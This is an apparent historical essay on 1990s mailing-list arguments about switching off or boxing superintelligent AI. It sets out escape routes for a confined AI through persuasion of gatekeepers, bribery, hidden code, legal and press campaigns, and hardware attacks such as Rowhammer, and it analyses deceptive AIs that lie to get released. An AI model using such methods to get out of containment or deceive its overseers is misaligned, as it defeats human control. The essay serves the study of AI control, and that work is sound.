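# How arguments about switching off dangerous AI developed on the extropian and related mailing lists

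## Who argued, where, and what had been said before 1996

In the 1990s and 2000s, subscribers to a few internet mailing lists argued about whether people could keep control of an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves. Some thought the problem was simple because somebody could just unplug the computer. Others replied that a clever enough machine would talk its way out of any confinement, or that people would come to need it too much to turn it off. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) writes that the oldest of these lists had hundreds of discussions, and that ideas from them went into the later public work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others. That claim is hard to test because the list's members had read earlier writers who made some of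 the same points, and five years of the members' own posts are largely missing.

### The lists

The oldest was the Extropians list, which began in 1991 and belonged to the Extropy Institute, an organisation headed by the philosopher Max More. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, opportunity and growth, among other things, and extropians want to increase it. In October 1996 the list's manager posted the welcome message for new subscribers (David McFadzean, 1996, *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). It describes people who hope to overcome human limits through science and technology, and whose interests range from life extension and nanotechnology to space colonisation and AI. Many of them called themselves libertarians.

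Newcomers also got a reading list, which included *Engines of Creation* by the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec. They were warned to use the mailing list for new information and "not as a forum for debating the basics". Anyone who came to argue for dying a natural death at sixty could expect other members to refute him and finally ignore him. The programmer Hal Finney, whom McFadzean quotes at length, told people with elementary questions to read the books first. This custom makes the threads harder to interpret today, because members who left an objection unanswered may have had no answer to it, or may have thought a book had already settled the matter.

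When a member wrote to the list's address, a program copied the message to every subscriber, and replies went to everyone by default. Under the rules, members were supposed to quote only a couple of lines of the message they were answering. Subject lines changed as the discussion did. A January 2001 post by Yudkowsky about working on AI, for example, sits under a heading that had earlier been about nanotechnological defences, and before that about homework. Anyone tracing an argument about AI through the archive therefore has to look under unrelated headings, and will often find replies that quote only a scrap of the original message.

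In *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) lists these prominent members: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and three men sometimes named as possible inventors of Bitcoin (Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo). Membership is weak evidence of involvement in the arguments, though, because a subscriber could read the list for years without posting about the control of machines.

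By August 1996 a separate transhuman list covered much the same ground as the Extropians list, and Eugene Leitl, an Extropians subscriber, thought keeping both going was overkill. More (1996), in *Extropians list archives*, answered that his own list had fewer nasty fights and spent less time on "clueing people in". Yudkowsky later started another list, SL4, specifically for discussing superhuman intelligence and its consequences. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top level of his scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they unsettle people.

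Yudkowsky is also the main link between the lists and the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 to build a self-improving AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute took its own position on off switches in 2000. For Yudkowsky, the question of whether anyone could restrain an AI was also about his own job, and this made some exchanges tense. In the January 2001 thread, he had just agreed with a member named John Marlow that people might be able to do nothing about a danger the two were discussing. Marlow was appalled that he was going ahead anyway. Yudkowsky asked why "machinophobes" always assume that researchers never think about the implications of their research.

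### Three arguments about control

A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Members often wrote "SI", or "Power" for an extreme case. A *seed AI* is an AI whose designers intend it to improve its own program repeatedly, using each improved version to make further improvements. This makes control more urgent, since the AI may have changed since its designers last inspected it. *Boxing*, which members also called containment or confinement, means running an AI on isolated hardware and restricting its contact with the outside world. The *gatekeeper* is the person who decides whether to let a boxed AI out.

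The **shutdown argument** is that a dangerous AI is no lasting threat because people can switch it off. This works only if people notice the danger in time and whoever controls the power is able and willing to cut it.

The **boxing argument** is that people should confine an AI before they need to switch it off. An AI with no network connection, robots or other means of acting can affect the world only through what it tells its keepers, who can examine each answer before using it. Critics reply that an AI already acts on the world by telling people things.

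According to the **dependence argument**, even if the switch works, using it would kill the people it was meant to protect, because they will have come to rely on machines for food, power and medicine.

Boxing helps to keep the off switch usable, because an AI that has never left its computer can't be running anywhere else. Dependence undermines both precautions. People who let an AI manage their country's electricity have agreed to let it out of the box, and they can't easily switch it off because they rely on it.

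### What the members inherited

Worry about machines taking over is much older than the lists. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), which Muehlhauser quotes, the English writer Samuel Butler observed that people were giving machines more power every day, and predicted that over the ages humans would find themselves "the inferior race". He called for an immediate war to destroy every machine, a crude version of the off switch. The urgency makes most sense if the war gets harder to win the longer people wait.

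In 1951, Alan Turing expected things to move faster. He wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser takes this prediction of a quick transition from Turing. For a discussion of the off switch itself, he turns in his timeline to I. J. Good, a statistician and Turing's wartime colleague.

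Good had been writing about such machines since 1959, when he argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association for dealing with the dangers. He also rebutted a suggestion, which he attributed to "some people", that we should be ready to cut the power. Muehlhauser reproduces this passage, which shows that the shutdown argument was already in circulation by 1970.

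His rebuttal is a story in which the machine first recommends the appointment of its own operators. It recommends paying them well and picks older men who don't fear losing their jobs. Next it replaces them with robots, which will not switch it off. It has its human opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, later imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as that of politicians.

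Good's machine wins because people keep taking its advice, and each piece of advice looks reasonable when it arrives. It does nothing technically clever, such as breaking a lock or copying itself. That makes the story hard to dismiss, but it also shows where people could resist. The machine has a say in who guards it, so a government could make the first stage fail by adopting a rule that no computer may advise on the staffing of its own control room. The machine could still influence the same people through its advice on other subjects.

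A writer named Cade had described that bind in 1966, in a passage also in Muehlhauser's timeline. A state that restricts the data it supplies to a superhuman machine gets worse political and economic decisions, but one that imposes no restrictions surrenders control of the nation to the machine's judgement. Cade expected rivalry between nations to push them towards surrendering control. Novelists were also working on the problem. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), an intelligent program learns to fake its own death so that it can gather strength in secret. A program that could do this might survive an attempt to switch it off without anyone noticing.

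Drexler was closer to the lists in date, and new subscribers were supposed to have read him. His chief worry in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler 1986) was nanotechnology, especially replicators, microscopic machines that copy themselves. He proposed that people experiment with them inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would have a workspace no wider than a human hair, surrounded by sensors, a demolition charge and a shell of diamond composite, and any attempt to break in or out would set off the charge and burn up the contents. The seal would let only information out. Drexler thought simple replicators would be easy to contain because they "will have no intelligence" and nobody would design them to escape. He wrote that it would be harder to keep people from stealing the technology, because these opponents were intelligent, and that no fixed wall would withstand organised, large-scale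 malice.

The sealed laboratory's design does not make sense for an AI because an AI, unlike a replicator, can use the stream of information to escape.

Drexler proposed other safeguards for AI. He compared a trustworthy system to a bridge with more cables than it needs, and suggested building an AI from many parts with different designs, letting some parts criticise and reject what others propose, and using whole AI systems to check and balance one another. He also suggested that speed would make AI safer, because machines that think a million times faster than people will have "more time for second thoughts".

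He also considered ways to avoid building such machines and rejected each. A researcher who abstained would leave the work to others. A national ban would give the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide treaty would have no clear line to enforce, since computing leads to AI by small steps, and inspectors could never be sure about "some hacker in a basement". Conquest would require a conqueror whom everybody could trust to stop its own research. Moravec, the other futurist on the reading list, reached a similar conclusion in 1988. He wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that people have "very little choice" about building them if their culture is to remain viable. A member who had done the reading therefore approached the question of control believing that abstaining was not an option.

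### Vinge's case against confinement

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He also reported Drexler's view that people could safely examine and use the results of superhuman devices by binding them with rules or confining them physically. Vinge thought neither method would work.

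His argument against physical confinement takes up two sentences of the paper. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Take a mind of ordinary human quality and run it much faster. Vinge calls the result "weak superhumanity".
2. Lock this mind in a house, with only a narrow data link to its masters outside.
3. Suppose the masters think a million times more slowly than the prisoner.
4. The prisoner then has years of its own time in which to plan, while very little time passes for the masters.
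5. Within those years it will come up with "helpful advice" that the masters take, and that incidentally sets it free.

The argument depends heavily on the ratio. At a million to one, a minute of outside time is nearly two years inside, and an hour is more than a century. A keeper who hesitates for ten seconds over the off switch gives the prisoner almost four months. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that rate is more than fifty thousand years of thought.

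In Vinge's argument, speed gives the prisoner only more time to think. The data link stays as narrow as before, and the masters read no faster. The prisoner must wait subjective years to see how they react to each suggestion, so it can theorize at length but run very few experiments. Vinge asserts that long thought would lead to escape, saying "there is little doubt", but does not argue for it. The ​claim is plausible, though, since people who build a machine for its advice will find it hard to keep refusing that advice.

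Vinge sharpened the difficulty himself when he asked, in an aside, whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to a single human insight. He raised the question to introduce "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind and not merely quicker, and he believed that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about that. But the question also weakens his argument about the locked house. If speed cannot get a dog to a human idea, it may not get a fast human to an idea that defeats every precaution. The locked house is more persuasive as a lower bound. If there is a serious chance that a merely fast person would get out, there is a greater chance that something fast and also cleverer than its keepers would.

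The wording changed within the year. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, the prisoner simply comes up with "a way to escape". The NASA version is the better argument because it explains how the prisoner gets out. The masters open the door themselves, as in Good's story of the operators.

Vinge made an economic argument against building rules into the machine's mind, such as the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous model. He objected to legal bans for the same reason, since forbidding a useful advance would only ensure that somebody else got it first. This argument would hold even if confinement worked perfectly, because a competitor could still build a machine without it.

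Vinge credited Good with seeing the runaway growth of intelligence but complained that he did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. The complaint is fair to the 1965 passage Vinge was quoting but not to Good's thinking in 1970. Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's essay on the Extropians list in September 1998 and passed on Vinge's answers. Good's article, however, was not on the reading list for newcomers, and a member who repeated its point about operators could easily have thought of it independently.

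### The missing years

Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the list's subscribers had agreed to keep discussions from before 1998 private, and that publishing them would need permission from everyone involved. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the post that the archive also held messages from 1996 and 1997. Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

On 25 July 1996 More told members that the list had moved to a new server under McFadzean and that posts were now being archived. A week later Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained why members should not expect the older posts to appear there. The former list had been private, and a member needed the writer's permission to forward a post to anyone else. Freeman saw one advantage in this, which was that people could speak without their employers hearing of it. But he concluded that anything of value from those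 years was "essentially lost".

The early postings are lost to the public, and the surviving statements conflict on whether copies existed. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, said on 3 August that there was no archive for the first five years. Eight days later More (1996), in *Re: Old Extropians Archives*, said that he had almost all the postings, mostly on floppy disks. In 1999 another member, Harvey Newstrom, recalled that the early list had been for paying members only and that nobody had archived it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was horrified and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. These statements are easiest to reconcile if no official archive existed but a few members kept private copies. More's account of private copies deserves more weight because he was describing his own disks.

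To rescue the material, Hanson suggested that one volunteer collect everyone's private files and permissions, then run a program to delete the words of anyone who had not agreed. More seconded the idea on 11 August, and by 23 August he was asking the list who had volunteered. The public record still begins in July 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* contains about 256,000 messages from that record.

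The gap makes it hard to tell who first made an argument. A post from 1996 or 1998 may be the earliest surviving statement of an argument that was already familiar in 1993. A message with a late date may also contain an early text, because in August 1996 Finney was rereading very old posts and thinking of sending some to the list again. Until Dai put up a mirror in 2012, the archive's settings kept search engines out, which made it hard for outsiders to check what members later remembered of the debates.

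Tabarrok, who read through the archive, was constantly surprised by how much of today's discussion of AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. Members may have worked out the arguments during the five unrecorded years, or they may have got them from reading Drexler, Moravec and Vinge. Readers cannot always tell which from the surviving posts.

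## 1996: a machine that cannot act until it wins trust

Five months into the surviving archive, two members of the Extropians list argued about whether talking to a confined AI could show that it was safe to release. In *Goal-based AI*, posted on 30 December, Lee Daniel Crocker (1996) proposed letting an AI reach any conclusion, even that it should kill him, as long as its hardware could not act on it until the AI had convinced him to trust it. By the next afternoon, Yudkowsky had replied that this rule would release the wrong machines.

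### Why Crocker moved the restraint to the hardware

Crocker, who called himself "an ordinary grunt programmer", had first proposed giving machines explicit moral codes that only their human creators could override. He was replying on 27 December to a claim that robots would treat humans as the Nazis treated Jews unless they were intelligent enough. Crocker thought the robots would have to be moral, and that intelligence did not guarantee this. He was not convinced by the novelist Ayn Rand's view that reason can derive ethics from the facts of the world, which would mean that a clever enough robot could reason its way to benevolence. Leitl doubted that moral codes would work, because he thought the real world was too fuzzy for simple rules to contain an AI safely.

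Yudkowsky thought permanently built-in values were dangerous as well as unworkable. On 8 December he had called the idea the greatest known danger to humanity, ahead of nuclear war. He told Crocker on 28 December that a Power would sooner or later try to get around any constraint, and that the contest would take place inside the Power's own mind, where it would almost certainly win. The next day he pointed out that evolution gave people strong drives, yet some of them choose celibacy. He argued that blocking every line of thought that might lead an AI to question the goal of protecting humans would cripple it. Blocking only some would leave islands of protectiveness in "a sea of resentment", and the resentment would direct most of what the AI did.

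Crocker replied that evolution is stupid and that human designers can do better, but he also changed the design. His version of 30 December leaves the AI's mind free and puts a physical gap between it and anything that moves. Yudkowsky's objections about unstable goals don't apply to this design, since the constraint is no longer one of the AI's goals. Yudkowsky accused him of changing his position. Crocker denied it, saying he had only ever wanted the machine hard-wired not to kill him. The two proposals are plainly different, and the second is better, though its weak point is the person who decides when to close the gap.

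### Valid reasons and convincing ones

Yudkowsky answered on the morning of 31 December. He wrote that if any words could persuade a human to let the AI out, a Power would know exactly which ones. It might not need an argument. A machine with a monitor might use subliminal suggestion, or images that work on the brain as commands, an idea he had come across in a science fiction novel.

He then gave up most of this second point. If the keepers restricted the AI to a teletype, which prints only text, they would probably be safe from coercion unless the machine could do something extraordinary with the electrons in its own circuits, a possibility he set aside as magic. That left persuasion, which he called the most powerful psychological coercion imaginable. The concession narrows the dispute to roughly the situation in Vinge's locked house, where the captive can get out only through what the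 keeper reads.

Crocker was not worried about a keeper who insisted on solid reasoning. He wrote that a robot really is safe if it can persuade its keeper of this by "valid reason", and that anyone who lets it play on his emotions until he opens the cage deserves what he gets.

A keeper can judge only whether an argument looks sound to him, so an unsound one may persuade him. A valid argument with one false premise proves nothing, and the crucial premises here concern the AI's own goals, for which the AI is the main source of evidence. Other people would also suffer from a careless keeper's mistake, so saying that he deserves his fate doesn't solve the problem.

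Crocker had great confidence in reason as a filter for ideas. In January 1997, in another argument, he described it as holding the keys to "the gate of knowledge", where one test decides which ideas get in. Eric Watt Forste, another member, questioned whether reason was anything more than a tradition, calling it "loose and messy and large". If Forste was right, a Power trying to get out would face one man's habits of judging arguments, which it could study, rather than a fixed test.

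Crocker admitted on 31 December that a malevolent intelligence might talk a "not-too-critical scientist" into releasing it. He wasn't sure that anyone could do much about this, but he would use the restraints anyway. That is sensible if the restraints are merely imperfect. In his next message, Yudkowsky tried to show that the intelligences that got past them would mainly be the malevolent ones.

### The selection argument

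Yudkowsky posted it at 13:50, less than an hour after Crocker's message. It runs as follows:

1. Humans are easy to fool, and emotion moves them whether they like it or not.
2. An honest Power tries to inform its keepers as fully as it can. It will probably stay in the box forever.
3. A malevolent Power says whatever works. It builds a model of its keeper and tries out sequences of statements on the model until it finds one that gets it released.
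4. Crocker's procedure therefore frees malevolent intelligences and locks up "the only beings capable of saving us".

The third step addresses a gap in Vinge's argument, in which the prisoner could run very few experiments on its masters. Yudkowsky's prisoner experiments on a copy of its master instead, and he asked Crocker to imagine a billion little simulations of himself, all being tested for the magic words. The method depends on the copy's accuracy, and the prisoner can't learn much about a person through a teletype.

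Yudkowsky used no mathematics, but the argument is about proportions and is easy to write down. Let *h* be the share of boxed AIs that are hostile. Let *a* be the chance that the keeper releases a hostile AI, and *b* the chance that he releases an honest one. Then the chance that a released AI is hostile is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{release}) = \frac{h\,a}{h\,a + (1-h)\,b}$$

In an invented example, 50 of 100 boxed AIs are hostile (*h* = 0.5), and the keeper releases hostile ones with probability 0.8 (*a*) and honest ones with probability 0.2 (*b*). He lets out 40 hostile AIs and 10 honest ones, so 80% of those released are hostile. Once an AI has persuaded him to release it, he should therefore raise his estimate that it is hostile from 50% to 80%. His estimate should rise whenever *a* is greater than *b*. If the two are equal, it should stay the same, and if *b* is greater, it should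 fall, as Crocker wanted.

However, the keeper still held back ten hostile AIs that he would have let out without a box. So the proportions alone don't show that Crocker's test is worse than nothing. That also depends on how much good or harm each kind of release would do. Suppose there is only one AI, with the same chances as before. If released, an honest AI does an amount of good *G* and a hostile one does an amount of harm *L*. An AI that stays in its box counts as zero.

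| Policy | Chance that a hostile AI gets out | Chance that an honest AI gets out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5*G* − 0.5*L* |
| Release if persuaded | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1*G* − 0.4*L* |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crocker's test beats free release only if *L* is more than four times *G*, and beats permanent confinement only if *G* is more than four times *L*. These conditions can't both hold, so one of the simpler policies is always better than the test. The same is true for any numbers with *a* greater than *b*. This result is in one way stronger than Yudkowsky's claim, but it doesn't specifically favour his policy. On these numbers, someone who thinks a hostile superintelligence would do more harm than an honest one would do good should keep the machine confined.

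### Are hostile AIs more likely to get out?

The argument now depends on whether *a* exceeds *b*. There is fairly good reason to expect that *a* is at least as large as *b*. A hostile AI can say anything an honest one can, and it can also lie, so it should do no worse if the two are equally clever and equally keen to leave.

An honest AI could change this by offering something that a liar cannot fake, such as a proof about its own program that a simple, separate checker could verify line by line. A keeper who released only AIs with such proofs would lower *a* and might raise *b*. This is the best version of Crocker's appeal to valid reason, because it replaces the keeper's impression with a mechanical check. However, someone must first define "safe" precisely enough to prove things about it, and the keeper has to know that the program in the proof is the one running in the box. If the definition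 is badly chosen, a hostile AI might be able to prove that it is "safe".

Nobody suggested this in the thread. When Yudkowsky pointed out that an evil Power could lie, Crocker called it a good point and wondered about hard-wiring honesty as well. He worried, though, that the AI could then hardly lie ethically in self-defence. Hard-wiring honesty would also bring back the kind of constraint on the AI's mind that he had just given up.

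The argument also doesn't apply to a keeper who never releases an AI, because *a* and *b* are then both zero and there are no released AIs to ask about. This policy keeps honest AIs locked up too. Yudkowsky's third step implies that no keeper could stick to it, since the right words would work "more or less inevitably". He only asserted this in 1996, and later tried to demonstrate it in the AI-Box experiments.

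In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured something a little like *a* and *b*. People took a quiz for money while a persuader steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. When the persuader was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they followed it 88.6% of the time when it pushed the right answer and 45.7% when it pushed the wrong one. With those rates for *b* and *a*, and half the AIs hostile, only about a third of the released AIs would be hostile. This seems to support Crocker, but many of the questions were trivia, so people could check the advice against what they already knew, and a gatekeeper has no such knowledge of an AI's intentions. The model's lead over paid human persuaders was also larger when it was deceiving people (10.3 percentage points) than when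 it was helping them (3.5).

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel, because its participants discussed conspiracy theories they were unsure about. Nearly all of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so *a* and *b* were about equal. In a later experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points but debunked theories roughly as well as before.

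Being free to lie helped the side defending a falsehood, which supports part of what Yudkowsky wrote. But his view that an honest Power would probably never get out looks too pessimistic, since truthful persuasion worked well in both studies. Neither study comes close to testing the full argument, because the models were not arguing for their own release or searching through simulations of the listener, and they were far less capable than Powers.

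Being stricter may not help the keeper either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AIs that people evaluate and penalise. Some comply, some only appear aligned, and some escape evaluation. People occasionally penalise compliant AIs by mistake, so very heavy penalties can favour the other two types. In one worked case, genuine compliance prevails only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56 on the model's scale. Something similar could happen with a boxed AI. Demanding more before opening the box helps the keeper only if the extra demands are harder for a hostile AI to meet than for an honest one.

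### Yudkowsky's alternative

Yudkowsky's own proposal was to "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose". The phrase about ethics summarised a theory he had posted on 3 December. Most goals serve other goals, as when a man crosses the room to get a tissue because he wants to stop an itch. Yudkowsky argued that a mind that keeps asking what its goals are for will find that the drives it started with have no justification, and will look for a goal that justifies itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and thought it would be the same for every observer. In his slogan, "emotion" means something like fixed drives, and "ethics" means whatever goals remain after this questioning. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

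This assumes that there is a moral truth and that a very intelligent mind would act on it, which is close to Rand's claim that Crocker had already declined to believe. Yudkowsky knew he had not proved this. On 2 December he had written that he could not disprove the existence of Powers unbound by ethics, although his "professional opinion" was that any Power smart enough to be a serious threat would be bound by ethics.

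The bet is hard to reconcile with the selection argument, since it is attractive only when *h* is small and the selection argument is frightening when *h* is large. If he was right about ethics, hostile Powers should be rare. If one in a hundred were hostile and the release rates stayed the same, only about 4% of released AIs would be hostile, and the main drawback of Crocker's box would be that it kept good AIs inside. If he was wrong, letting them all out would be reckless. He could have replied that a good designer makes *h* small, but then the safety would come from the design, and his theory described what such a mind would discover without explaining how to build one.

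Forste objected on 31 December that nobody had adequately explained the distinction between ethics and emotion. The complaint was fair, because the theory describes how a mind might come to ask what its goals are for, but it is much less clear why the answer would motivate a mind that had no feelings about it. Two hours later Yudkowsky declined to explain it again, saying he had already written many kilobytes on the subject, including several posts and a web page.

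### Forste's doubts about hostile superintelligence

Forste added that he was not much worried about malevolent superintelligences, and referred readers to his late August post, "The SI That Ate Chicago". He had argued in that post that humanity has a lot of computing power, and that a superintelligence would solve problems better by working with human researchers than by eating them. Part of the post survives in a reply by another member, Dan Clemmensen.

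He developed this on 3 September, in a discussion that also touched on the off switch. Bostrom had written that people would simply switch off a moderately clever AI if it misbehaved in a laboratory. He was more worried about one that thought a million times faster than a human brain. It might steer a whole society through subtle, reasonable-seeming suggestions while appearing perfectly decent, and he thought that a single malicious one would probably be able to annihilate humanity within decades. Hanson agreed that people would be at the mercy of one mean AI far ahead of everyone else. He expected instead that AIs would be close to one another in ability and could police each other. (Yudkowsky's selection argument is a problem for this as well, if the AIs that would do the policing are the ones still in their boxes.)

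Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, agreed with Bostrom that a superintelligence could manipulate people, having seen how much turmoil books could cause, but doubted that it would want to destroy civilisation. He argued that it would have many projects, that most of them would go better with human cooperation, and that a wish to destroy civilisation would interfere with the rest. He compared this wish to bloodlust in people, which their desires for sex, money and other things usually restrain. In another post that day, he drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is local and scattered among individuals. A superintelligence "can only compute", Forste wrote, so it would need sensors and limbs to do anything. Five billion humans already had these, along with local knowledge that it could best obtain by trading with them.

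This gives a superintelligence a reason to trade with people for as long as they are the cheapest way to get things done. Clemmensen thought that would last only weeks. He expected the machine to take over a good deal of money, hire humans to build the first nanotechnology, and then make better sensors and limbs for itself. He also thought a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without malice. In his simplest example, it wants as much computing capacity as possible and turns all available resources into computers, destroying humanity as a side effect.

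Clemmensen's example also affects the selection argument, because an AI that merely wants more computers has as much reason as a malevolent one to lie to its gatekeeper. So *h* has to include every AI that would be disastrous if released, whether or not it wishes anyone harm. Forste had asked for solid counterarguments, and this one came the next day. When Forste returned to the subject on 31 December, he wrote that he had nothing new to add to his August post.

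## December 1998: could a superintelligence be contained?

On 9 December 1998, Brian Atkins asked the Extropians list whether members had ever discussed how to contain an AI securely, for example a superintelligent one. Many of them seemed to think that it would break out whatever anyone did, which he found "a little far-fetched". Members had discussed this two years earlier, when Yudkowsky told Crocker that a keeper who could be persuaded to release an AI would mostly release liars. But the two members who answered Atkins most fully, Yudkowsky and Billy Brown, did not refer him to that exchange.

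Members had been arguing for days about giving AIs moral goals, and on 7 December 1998 Bostrom had suggested a clause that would let humans overrule an AI's other laws by democratic decision. Atkins, then a sceptic, asked why keeping the AI in a locked room would not be enough. He later became a director of the Singularity Institute, and by November 2000 he was writing as "we" about an AI project's safety plans.

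### Six ways out

Brown (1998), in *RE: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, gave six reasons why he thought nobody could contain a superintelligence:

1. Nobody has managed it even for programs that humans write. Some operating systems come close, but Brown couldn't think of one that had never had a serious security problem.
2. A superintelligence would need much faster machines running much more complex programs, which would be harder still to secure.
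3. An AI would be a far better programmer than any human, so its attacks would be sneakier than those of human hackers.
4. People have to talk to an AI to find out what it is like. It could persuade or bribe someone to let it out, or give away valuable programs that contain "seeds of itself".
5. It could argue in law that it is a person and that its keepers are holding it as a slave. Brown thought this would be easy to argue because it would be true, and that the keepers would probably lose.
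6. Reporters would talk to it, and it could run a press campaign as the "poor, helpless, exploited" AI.

In the earlier arguments, Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's boxed Power both had to persuade their keepers to release them. The lawsuit and the press campaign could free Brown's AI even if its gatekeeper still wanted it locked up, because a judge might order him to release it.

Yudkowsky's separate answer also began with software flaws. Sun had announced a security flaw in its programming language, Java. Yudkowsky couldn't recall whether an AI could have escaped through it, but he argued that even a language designed for security was not secure enough "to bet the planet on". He then turned to persuasion. The human brain devotes great complexity to it, he wrote, but people's defences evolved against other humans, which leaves them vulnerable to a different kind of attacker. A superintelligence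 that fully understood this system might control people like puppets, and it would need only one person to make the first opening. This is a decent reason to expect the AI's keepers to have weaknesses, although a boxed AI would still have to find them.

Yudkowsky also thought the hardware might fail. Attackers could already use radiation to cause errors in hardened chips and then exploit the faulty arithmetic. He suspected that a sufficiently clever AI could find physical tricks of its own, although in 1996 he had set such tricks aside as magic. The comparison is loose, since those attackers had equipment outside the chip and an AI would have only the computer it was running on. The idea became more credible in 2014, when computer scientists described an attack now called Rowhammer, in which a program changes data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby memory. An AI could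 use a similar attack to defeat the software confining it, but this would not physically move it out of the room.

His last point was about speed. Java ran about ten times slower than the language C++, and he guessed that security good enough for a superintelligence would slow it down a thousandfold. Less scrupulous groups would then have an AI ten years earlier. A thousandfold slowdown amounts to a ten-year delay if computers double in speed every year, because ten doublings multiply speed by 1,024. If they double every eighteen months, the delay is fifteen years.

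The case against using a box depends largely on how much it would slow development. Flawed software, gullible staff and leaky hardware are reasons not to rely on a box, but not reasons to do without one. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be a 5% chance of everything going right and asked whether anybody was that desperate. If the box caused no delay, a 5% chance of holding a hostile AI would be better than none, provided it didn't make its owners careless. If it added ten years, a careful group might lose the race to somebody who didn't use one. Vinge had made the same objection to safety rules. Yudkowsky did not support his guess about the length of the delay.

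### The sealed company site

Atkins (1998) answered Brown within an hour. In *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, he imagined a large company that develops its own "slave SI AI" to bring down its corporate rivals. The company puts the machine in a physically secure room, cuts it off from the internet and all other computers, and makes everyone who deals with it follow very strict procedures. Atkins thought this should hold the AI, barring "some kind of silly plot device" from television and "assuming no wild physics discoveries".

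Brown's reasons concern machines, individuals and institutions, and the sealed site deals with some of them much better than others.

| Where the weakness lies | Brown's reasons | What the sealed site does about them |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Insecure software, more complex systems, an AI that programs better than people | Limits a successful break-in to the computers in the room |
| Individuals | Persuasion, bribery, gifts of programs with hidden contents | Makes these harder, as long as staff keep to the procedures |
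| Institutions | A claim to legal personhood, a press campaign | Keeps lawyers and reporters away, as long as the company can keep its secret |

The site guards best against an AI escaping through weaknesses in the machines. An AI that got past every software barrier in the room would still control only a computer with no outside connection. Atkins rules out the stranger escape routes that Yudkowsky had in mind only by making an assumption about physics.

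The company could also make bribery harder with strict procedures, such as requiring two people at every conversation and searching both on the way out. But whoever writes the procedures at the company can relax them. The directors built the site because they wanted something from the AI, so an AI that cannot corrupt a guard may still be able to offer the directors a good reason to change the rules.

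Brown assumed that reporters would get to talk to the AI. But a company secretly using an AI against its competitors would have good reason to keep reporters out, and an AI in a sealed room couldn't file a lawsuit. An unhappy employee could still leak the story or find the AI a lawyer, and Atkins had made the lawyer's case easier to argue by calling the AI a slave.

In his reply that evening, Brown said little about the locks and asked what the company would have its AI do. It might write programs that no human could understand for computers outside the vault, or design equally incomprehensible machines for the company to build. Or it might explain how to solve social, political and economic problems, and people would act on its advice. If the AI became a superintelligence, Brown wrote, anything that came out of the vault would be "a trap capable of freeing it, destroying us, or both".

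This is a strong answer to Atkins's example, because the company can't beat its rivals without using what the AI produces. But "anything" goes too far. Suppose the company asks only for the prime factors of a large number, listed from smallest to largest. There is only one right answer, and an ordinary computer can check it. The AI can refuse or delay, but it can't hide a program in the factors. A long piece of software is different, because thousands of versions would do the job and the AI chooses which one to hand over. The risk therefore depends heavily on what the owners ask for, and a company trying to destroy its competitors will want products and plans more than factors.

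Brown also conceded that the company might get something useful from an AI that was "merely Transhuman", beyond human ability but well short of a superintelligence. A year later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, made a similar but more grudging concession. He imagined facing an AI with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times his own intelligence, running on an isolated computer and able only to print text. He would start out absolutely determined not to release it. He wrote that this "might be a fair fight", though he expected to lose eventually if he kept talking to the AI and didn't smash the machine. He gave himself no chance against a Power. Both of Atkins's opponents therefore allowed that a box might hold a slightly superhuman AI for a while.

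### Fifteen minutes

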